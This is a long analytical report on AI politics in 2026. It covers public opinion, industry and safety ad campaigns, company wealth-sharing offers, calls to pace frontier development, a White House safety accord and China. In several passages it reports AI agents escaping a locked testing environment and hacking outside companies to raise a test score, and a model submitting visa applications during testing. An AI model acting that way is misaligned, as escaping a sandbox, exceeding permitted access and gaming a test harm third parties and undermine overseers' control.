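Safety groups have difficulty connecting everyday complaints about AI to catastrophic risk. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to the recent escape of an OpenAI model that hacked other systems, and only then turned to future catastrophe. Dial tests can help a campaign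 choose its wording, but they can't measure how much a message changes opinion because every participant hears it.

People who attend a talk about extinction risk from AI can be persuaded to worry more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while no self-described expert raised theirs and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the general public. The survey also had no comparison group, and some people may have given higher answers because they knew what the event was meant to show.

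In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation, while political ideology made no difference. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. A campaign that makes AI seem riskier may therefore increase support for rules, although people who already want rules may also be quicker to see risks.

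Experiments on other political issues suggest that much of the effect would soon fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how much British adults changed their political opinions, relative to a control group, after talking with an AI model that tried to persuade them. It found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up its participants in September 2026. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero, and the effect of AI persuaders had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

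These were conversations, which in the British study were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. A short advertisement would probably have less effect, though campaigns can repeat it. If the effect of FLI's February ads faded at a similar rate, little of it would have lasted until November without repetition. Build American AI's sign-up ads avoid this problem because they ask people to act at once. Someone who phones Congress the same week has already helped the campaign, even if the ad's effect on them later fades.

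### Opinion over the same months

Americans became more worried about AI while these campaigns were running. In June 2026, 71% of adults told Pew they expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*, 2026). By October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, while 27% said the pace was about right (The National, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*, 2026).

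Opinion might have become even more negative without the industry's advertising, so the shift doesn't prove that the advertising failed. Pew's comparison also starts in 2024, a year or more before Build American AI began. News about AI incidents, layoffs and electricity bills reached far more people than either campaign could, and Build American AI's $600,000 of sign-up ads were unlikely to change national opinion.

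State results are no better as evidence of whether the ads worked. Build American AI chose Ohio and Kansas for its data-centre campaign, probably because opposition there was already strong, and voters in both states then approved restrictions. FLI advertised in Maine, where eight towns restricted data centres in November, but its ads were about AI safety and should not be credited with those votes. Either group could learn much more by running ads in randomly chosen media markets and polling people both there and in markets without the ads.

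### What the companies offered

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The twelve-page paper proposed a public wealth fund that would pay citizens directly, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay, The Decoder reported. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains that the fund would include people who own no shares. If machines do more of the work, more income goes to their owners, so people who live on wages need another way to share in it.

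The paper did not commit OpenAI to any of these ideas. The web page that introduces it, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls them "intentionally early and exploratory". The only money the page offers is for research, in grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. Anthropic's policy paper of October 2025 had also suggested wealth funds, taxes on computing power and help for displaced workers, as the political economist Andy Hall notes in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. Governments would have to enact nearly all of these ideas.

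OpenAI has also proposed donating between 1% and 5% of the company to the federal government to start a public fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. It made the proposal in talks with White House officials that had gone on for more than a year. Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stayed out of the plan at that point.

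Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, describe a larger version from Altman in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia would each hand over 5% of their shares. They value those shares at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of them each year and the price rose by 10% a year, the sales would bring in about $1.4 trillion over a decade. That would give each of roughly 340 million Americans about $400 a year until the fund ran out at the end of the decade. Hill and Menke want a permanent fund like Norway's, which invests its capital and uses the returns to help finance the state.

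Anthropic has made the most concrete offer. Its *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, announced a fund with 5% of the company's shares. The fund could make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, and might address problems such as AI's effect on workers. Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had transferred 846,840,960 shares by the time it went public. At the $83 offer price given in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), they were worth about $70 billion. Shared equally among Americans, this would provide a single payment of about $200 each, roughly a day's pay. But if the fund supported only people who had lost their jobs to AI, and there were a million of them, it could pay each one $70,000.

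The board may also add up to 2% of the shares each time the price rises 50% above the previous milestone. A tenfold rise would pass five milestones, so the fund could end up with 15% of the company. Anthropic says that about a fifth of its stock is already meant for the public good, but most of this comes from pledges by its founders and employees, who will decide where to give.

| Offer | Mechanism | Amount | What binds the company |
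|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, policy paper of April 2026 | National wealth fund, new taxes, shorter working week | None from OpenAI, apart from research grants | Nothing, unless governments legislate |
| Altman's plan for six companies | Each gives 5% of its shares to the government | About $800 billion | Nothing yet; the other companies would also have to agree |
| Anthropic, Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares held by a company-owned fund | About $70 billion at the offer price | Shares transferred, but the company controls the fund |
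| Musk | One SpaceX share for every American child | About $11 billion | A public promise |

The fund holds Anthropic shares, but nothing obliges it to spend them quickly. It is a limited liability company owned by Anthropic, and the rule requiring charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their endowment each year doesn't apply to it. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, as saying the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". The structure has one advantage for ordinary people, because the fund can more easily pay individuals who would not qualify for help from a charity.

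The public has no say in who runs Anthropic. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects four of its seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to choose the other three. The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's filings also let it decide how to measure its benefit to society, according to experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

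Musk responded to Anthropic's fund by recommending that companies give shares "directly to the public". The next day he promised a SpaceX share to every child in America in 2027. The Los Angeles Times valued the 73 million shares at close to $11 billion, or about $148 per child. Rivalry between two AI companies had brought ordinary people a second, more direct offer within a day. But Musk didn't explain how he would carry it out, and a promise made to outdo a rival is easy to forget once press coverage fades.

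It is unclear how much public opinion influenced these offers. Anthropic made its announcement sixteen days before the election, at a time of growing hostility to AI, and the critic Gary Marcus accused it of "trying to curry public favor". But the announcement also came a month before the company's stock market debut, and investors needed to know about the shares before buying any. The founders had already pledged, before that autumn, to give away 80% of their wealth. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if strict rules lowered the share price, which might make it a more lenient regulator.

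### Whether companies can settle with the public early

Hall thinks such offers can't settle the matter. In May 2026, he distinguished anxiety about AI from a real backlash, by which he meant concrete demands for punitive policies. He saw a lot of anxiety but hardly any backlash. The labour bills he found in state legislatures were modest, mostly limiting how employers use AI to monitor workers or make decisions about them. He noted that even Bores was proposing less than OpenAI and Anthropic had.

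Hall predicted that the backlash would start if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and people clearly blamed AI. He admitted the threshold was arbitrary, but based it on past elections, which suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. A two-point loss would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. But that relationship comes mostly from ordinary recessions. In the "jobless prosperity" of Hall's title, the economy would boom while people lost their jobs, and voters might be angrier because others were getting rich. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller rise in unemployment. They forecast a rate of 6% in 2030 if AI advances rapidly, which is less than two points above any starting rate over 4%.

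Hall gives three reasons why an early offer would fail. Powerful groups have agreed to major social contracts under pressure, as when strikes and populist movements pushed Franklin Roosevelt towards the New Deal. The companies also lack legitimacy, because they caused the problem and would be writing the terms before the people affected had organised. And once jobs disappeared, people would demand much more than the companies are now proposing, perhaps bans on AI in whole sectors or the break-up of the largest firms.

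Otto von Bismarck is a counterexample. He introduced health insurance for German workers in 1883, partly to win them away from the socialists, and he did so before they could force him to. But he was responding to an existing movement, and his offer did not settle its demands, since the socialists kept gaining votes.

Events since May support Hall's point about escalation. Hill and Menke report that Sanders wants a 50% tax on AI companies' stock. That is ten times the share Altman suggested, and there has been no mass unemployment yet. Events support Hall's threshold less well. In November, voters banned data centres and removed officials who had approved them, which are both concrete and punitive acts. Hall had thought that opposition to data centres was mostly about local development, and he was largely right, so his prediction about jobs is still untested, but AI companies already face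 costly demands.

An offer can also be useful without settling anything. Now that OpenAI has proposed a tax on AI earnings, it will find it harder to call one ruinous, and the next politician to suggest such a tax can quote OpenAI's paper. People also have some reason to accept money early, since workers could no longer strike for it once AI had replaced them.

Hall would rather have the companies publish data on how AI is affecting jobs and make commitments that take effect only if measured unemployment reaches a set level. Anthropic's fund is somewhat similar, but its trigger is the company's share price. In a jobless boom, the share price and unemployment might well rise together, so the fund could grow just when people needed it, though the board can decide not to add the shares. Hall's version would be automatic, but someone would have to establish that AI had caused the unemployment,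 and a company facing a large payment would have a strong incentive to dispute that. A law could take that decision away from the companies, but in May Hall had found no state or federal bill that planned for job losses on the scale the companies were predicting.

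## The argument over slowing down, in Washington and Beijing

In the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies began publicly asking for ways to slow AI down. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a letter on 28 July, and Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the whole industry to slow down. In September, President Trump called public fears about AI "a hoax". On 29 September, five weeks before the election, he and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord.

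The industry had already shown that it could soften the administration's plans. In early June, Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before release. The signed order gave officials 30 days with each model, down from 90 in a draft. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, said Trump put off signing the stricter draft after objections from the industry, including his former adviser David Sacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the final order.

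### A letter from inside the companies

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman later said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

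A week later, the employees published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces the next AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 names on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later.

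*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but were not asking anyone to slow down yet. People who disagreed about whether a slowdown would ever be necessary could therefore sign the same letter. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, so this was not a revolt against management. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi.

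Employees still have influence over these companies that most citizens lack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described using it against his competitors. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei benefits from telling this story, but the method should work as long as good researchers are scarce.

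### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

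He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

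Amodei warned that some forms of the second step would be "legally challenging" without government support, probably because competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. The developers face what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground. Evaluators inside every company would help because they could confirm that rivals were keeping their promises.

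Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly to Amodei, since Anthropic buys data-centre capacity from him, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* pointed out.

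The technology critic Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which gives them good reason to accept his plan and outsiders good reason to want a say in it. He didn't rely on goodwill alone, since he also asked governments to require other companies to take the first step of his plan.

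### What the companies signed

Trump opposed slowing down. At the United Nations in September, he and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected any regulation in advance of harm, while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global standards, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The Czech news site iDNES also reported Trump's view that nobody can put the brakes on AI, in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*

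The accord came out of a White House lunch. Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed it alongside Trump. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack other systems.
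2. An internal team makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for breaking it and no limit on the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

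On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. He had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". The statements of these two months had different audiences and asked the public to believe different things:

| Statement | Addressed to | What it asked the public to believe | Reported by |
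|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | The US government | The world may need to slow automated AI research and lacks the tools | MLex |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Other developers and governments | Developers can slow down without giving up America's lead | Amodei |
| Musk's reply, September | Users of X | Research will continue, but companies can hold back the results | Outlook India |
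| Trump's UN speech, September | Other governments | Regulating AI in advance is a mistake | MercoPress |
| Accord, 29 September | Customers and the public | Companies can check their own models, with outside help | Republic World |

### Voters, incidents or the companies' own wishes

The companies' wishes best explain what the accord contains. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators. The companies were already taking some of the other steps, or had promised to, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSVN, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord asked less of them than Amodei had. It set no limits on pace and didn't give auditors the permanent access he had proposed.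 It also gave governments no power to intervene when a dangerous model is about to be released, which he had argued for in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Voters wanted more than this. In a Quinnipiac University poll published on the day of the signing, more than seven in ten preferred candidates who backed stricter AI safeguards. If the White House had wanted to satisfy them, it would have offered at least some rules with penalties. Instead, it signed something close to the most that both Trump and the companies could accept.

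The companies' wishes don't explain why Trump changed his position. His officials had distrusted the leading safety evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down, Eastland reported. Her explanation for the change was that AI had become politically charged before the election. The Associated Press similarly described the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought it showed a government "listening to concerns without backing off" its view that regulation hurts innovation, in The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*

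But Americans had been wary of AI for at least a year, so their opinion alone can't explain why the accord came in September. The security incidents help explain the timing. The clause on preventing models from hacking other systems almost describes the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI cancelled a model's release over safety concerns the day before the signing. The incidents weren't enough on their own either, because Trump was still dismissing the fears as a hoax two months after the Hugging Face attack, according to The National's *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter fears* (2026). Most likely, the incidents made an existing worry harder to dismiss, and the election gave the White House a deadline to respond.

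The administration kept working on AI policy after the election, which suggests that the accord was more than a campaign event. In October it had set up an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The group's first action followed another incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026).

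On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. The companies are to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. But Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, which gave the companies and the White House another reason to show that voluntary measures could work.

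### Whether a promise delays a law

Critics objected that the accord would reassure people without restraining anyone. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said it lets companies "define what counts as safety". Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that self-regulation could produce "only minimal safeguards". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the AI race could protect Americans.

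An accord can weaken support for a law without changing anyone's opinion of AI. If voters believe somebody is already dealing with the problem, they have less reason to press their representatives, and the representatives can say they are waiting to see whether the promises work. After the signing, Zuckerberg said the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. He had also told reporters that they were good first steps and that the companies might do more.

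Supporters say that a voluntary approach leaves room for innovation and has more force than it appears to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said that companies need freedom to improve safety as well as capability. Sacks argued that existing security laws would punish companies for neglect. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company careful beforehand, but less so if a disaster could cost more than the company is worth, because its owners can't lose more than that.

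Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, offered a compromise in which independent auditors would report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That agency would need some distance from politics. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been told to report informally to the White House as well, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

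So far the accord doesn't seem to have quieted the demand for legislation. In November, Amodei welcomed it but called for a law based on five principles, including "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. Senior Democrats had already planned to wait, so the lack of a federal law that autumn isn't evidence that the accord succeeded as a delaying tactic. They expected to win the House and saw no advantage in publishing a bill before then, according to a news briefing on Rep. Lieu's website. A month before the vote, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that the industry was also preparing for Democrats to win the House.

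Legislators can also use the accord against the companies. Six large companies have signed a statement that outside audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". If one of them later opposes a law requiring such audits, it will have to explain what changed.

### The race with China

American politicians and companies cite competition with China to defend almost every position on the pace of AI. Leading the Future and the White House cite it to oppose state regulation. Josh Gottheimer, a moderate Democrat from New Jersey, cited it to defend building data centres, writing that "we need to keep building the infrastructure that allows us to lead." In June, a more senior New Jersey Democrat had called for a freeze on building them.

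Amodei uses the same rivalry to argue for a slowdown that stops short of a pause. He considers a full halt infeasible and undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes slowing development in democratic countries while keeping export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. In July, Anthropic also called for action against "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. These measures would help preserve the lead that a slowdown might use up, and would also protect Anthropic from competitors.

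The argument depends on what China would do if America slowed down. If Chinese developers continued at full speed regardless, every month of American delay would reduce America's lead. If they too feared losing control of their systems, both governments might prefer a verified limit. Neither government can safely take the other's word, which is why Amodei centred his third step on verification.

The Trump administration has treated China as a possible partner on AI safety. It agreed to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei praised. A hotline doesn't limit what either country builds, and Washington and Moscow had one for most of the Cold War while continuing their arms race. But the agreement is hard to reconcile with the claim that any caution amounts to surrender.

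Voters don't seem to find the race decisive. Nearly eight in ten told Quinnipiac they put safety above the race to dominate AI. The word "dominate" may have made the race sound unattractive, but Change Research also found that a majority favored stricter rules when its poll mentioned falling behind China.

Rivalry also lets politicians discredit opponents by suggesting that a foreign government is stirring them up. To support that claim, investigators would have to identify the accounts or the money and then show that Americans saw the material and acted on it, since even a real foreign campaign might reach almost nobody. Residents of Piqua and Ottawa had complaints about their own officials and feared for their towns, which is enough to explain why they organised.

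### How Beijing presents AI, and what publics abroad think

The Chinese government presents AI at home mainly as a source of growth and better services. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for spreading the technology through industry, health care and public administration. Abroad, it presents itself as a supporter of common rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that a few countries and companies could end up controlling the technology. This position suits China because American export controls keep it from buying the best chips. It also appeals to governments that fear depending on either China or the United States, especially after an American president rejected common rules at the United Nations.

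People in China are much more optimistic about AI than Americans are. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cited an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI products and services did more good than harm. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population. Some Chinese respondents may also have avoided criticising a technology that their government promotes. But the 44-point gap is probably too large for these problems to explain entirely.

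Americans are also unusually worried about AI compared with people in other democracies. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, not including China. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in Italy and a higher one than in any other country surveyed. The median across all 25 countries was 34%, and the share in South Korea, another major technology producer, was 16%.

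In the seven-country survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, China was among the countries where support for regulation was highest. Chinese respondents could be optimistic about AI and still want the state to control it, though American campaigns tend to treat those views as contradictory.

### Opinion without competitive elections

Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who set AI policy, but they can sometimes embarrass those officials or the companies they regulate. In September 2020, the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of food-delivery apps whose algorithms set such short deadlines that riders broke traffic laws to meet them. The article spread widely online, and within about a day the two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, promised to allow riders more time. National rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 required platforms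 to protect workers' rights when assigning orders and setting pay and hours. Public anger probably led to the companies' quick promises, but its influence on the rules is less clear, because Beijing was already tightening its control over large technology companies for its own reasons.

An experiment suggests that Chinese local officials respond to the public to avoid protests and trouble with their superiors. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments through their websites. About a third replied to a plain request. Counties were considerably more likely to reply when the writer threatened to organise a protest or complain to higher officials, but claiming to be a loyal party member made no difference.

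The government also limits people's ability to organise. Gary King, Pan and Margaret Roberts found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) that censors left many harsh criticisms of the state online but removed posts that could lead people to act together. China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly require security assessments of services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people.

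A complaint about a delivery algorithm can succeed under such a system because officials can fix the problem without giving up anything important to them. People who wanted to slow the national AI programme, however, would have to organise across many cities against one of the leadership's priorities, and censors would have reason to stop them early. American opponents of fast development have also had limited success with their president, but they could advertise against his party and then vote.

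## When public opinion changed an outcome and when it did not

Voters decided the outcome directly in only one of the seven contests, the local votes on data centres. Public opinion probably contributed to changes in several others, but in each of those another cause could explain much of the result.

| Contest | Who appealed to the public | Channel | What changed | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
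| New York primary | Leading the Future, after the legislature passed the RAISE Act; then Public First | Primary votes | Bores lost narrowly, and the threat to other legislators seems to have weakened | Lasher's local support; rival donors' money |
| November general election | Both networks, and candidates who attacked data centres | Votes | Democrats won Congress; Abbott and Donalds moved towards restrictions | An ordinary midterm swing, plus anger about prices and corruption |
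| Preemption | State officials, children's groups and artists; Trump on the other side | Pressure on senators, mostly through state officials | The Senate dropped the moratorium, and later proposals protected children and artists | State officials defending their own powers |
| Data-centre ballot measures | Mostly residents whose officials had overruled them | Binding votes, recalls and petitions | 40 of 41 measures went against developers | Local worries about bills and land, not AI |
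| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Anthropic, after private talks failed | Employees, customers and the press | OpenAI tightened its contract within days | Criticism from staff and specialists, with little part for the wider public |
| Offers to share the gains | OpenAI and Anthropic | Fear of future taxes and regulation | Anthropic put 5% of its shares in a fund it controls | Its stock market listing and its founders' earlier pledges |
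| Slowing down | Employees of AI companies, then Amodei | Scarce staff and the coming election | Six companies signed a voluntary accord | Security incidents, and promises the companies had already made |

There is no good evidence that a campaign changed many people's minds in any of these contests. The campaigns for stricter rules could rely on existing opinion, while the industry had the harder task of changing it and often avoided trying. It ran advertisements about immigration or corporate money, and in Utah the White House killed a bill by writing to one legislative leader.

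### Towns, states and Washington

A resident of Piqua who opposed Meta's data centre could vote on the commissioners who had approved it and, separately, on large data centres. Someone who wanted independent audits of frontier developers could only vote for a member of Congress, who also had positions on prices, immigration and the war in Iran. That member would then need the support of 60 senators and the president. At each step, someone else can weaken or drop the demand.

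Elections for some state offices are nearly as specific to one issue as a ballot measure. Georgia elects the five members of its Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies. Democrats won two seats in 2025, when the effect of data centres on bills was a major issue. They gained a third in November 2026 and took control for the first time since 1996, as Ruddock recounts. The national swing to the Democrats must have helped with the third seat, but voters could punish the commission over their electricity bills with a vote that did not also choose a president or a senator.

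Culpepper's idea of structural power helps explain a weakness of local votes. A company has structural power when a government depends on its investment, so it may get its way without lobbying anyone. In Culpepper's example, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks but kept its bargains with the German carmakers it depended on for growth. Harwood's voters depended on Applied Digital in a similar way once the company had started building and could threaten to take its tax payments elsewhere, while Edgewater had no such investment to lose.

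### Stopping a project and writing a rule

People were better at blocking policies and projects than at getting new rules passed. Opponents of preemption stopped the moratorium, and towns stopped construction, but nobody got a federal law with penalties for unsafe AI. A town's ban is also a new rule, but it takes only one vote to pass, and it works because a developer needs the town's permission to build.

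In most of the country, a company doesn't need permission to train a frontier model. The public therefore has no permission to withhold until a legislature requires it, and the industry finds passage of that requirement the easiest step to block.

OpenAI's contract is a partial exception, because critics got new terms added in a weekend. Only one company and one department had to agree, and neither needed a vote.

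Data centres ranked low as an issue in national polls, but they could dominate local politics in a town with a proposed site. National rankings therefore understate the public's leverage over town decisions. They are a better guide to what happens to a complicated statute like Colorado's AI Act.

The ballot measures were local, concrete, salient and mostly prohibitions, so their success can't show which of these features mattered most. Two other results are slight evidence that being local may matter less than having an official who controls a permit and fears the voters. The Harwood vote was local and salient, but the developer's side won easily. In Texas, Abbott halted permits for the whole state when he was in danger of losing office.

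### Where the two theories hold

The losing side turned to the public in Piqua, in Ottawa and in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, as Schattschneider's theory would suggest. But Edgewater's council had already won when it sent its ban to the voters. A winning side can also have good reason to involve the public if the public can make its victory harder to undo.

Widening a dispute also carried risks that Schattschneider's account of Tom, Dick and Harry leaves out. When officials blacklisted Anthropic, they held its appeals to the press against it. In November, people angry about data centres became part of a much larger fight over Trump and the cost of living. This helped Democrats in general, including some whom Leading the Future had spent money to elect.

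The data-centre votes fit Culpepper's view that business loses power as salience rises. The White House accord partly fits it too, since Trump stopped calling people's fears a hoax and invited the companies to sign the accord. But while rising salience got people a response, it gave them little say over the contents, which were mostly things the companies had already offered.

The failed moratorium fits this pattern less well. Most voters weren't paying attention, so business should have won, but state officials were following the issue. Public Knowledge later got the FRONTIER Act narrowed in much the same way, by persuading its sponsors. Quiet politics favours organised groups with access to decision-makers, which are usually but not always businesses.

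### Whether policy usually follows opinion

Seven contests over one technology can't show how much influence Americans have in general. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure that influence. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from polls conducted between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether each one happened within four years. They compared the outcomes with the estimated views of people in the middle of the income distribution, the views of people at the 90th percentile (their "economic elites") and the positions of interest groups.

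Gilens and Page found that support from middle-income people, considered alone, predicted whether a policy would pass, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they put middle-income people, the affluent and interest groups into one model, the coefficient for middle-income people fell to 0.03, which is statistically no different from zero. In that model, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" and usually get what they want only when the affluent want it too.

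Bashir (2015) showed that Gilens and Page's method has trouble separating the influence of affluent and middle-income people, because the two groups mostly agree. The correlation between their views was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir generated artificial data in which middle-income people had influence, with a coefficient of about 0.4, but the method still estimated their influence as practically zero in more than a fifth of his trials. He also pointed out that the model explained less than 10% of the variation in outcomes. When at least 80% of affluent people wanted a change, they got it only 52% of the time, compared with 47% for middle-income people.

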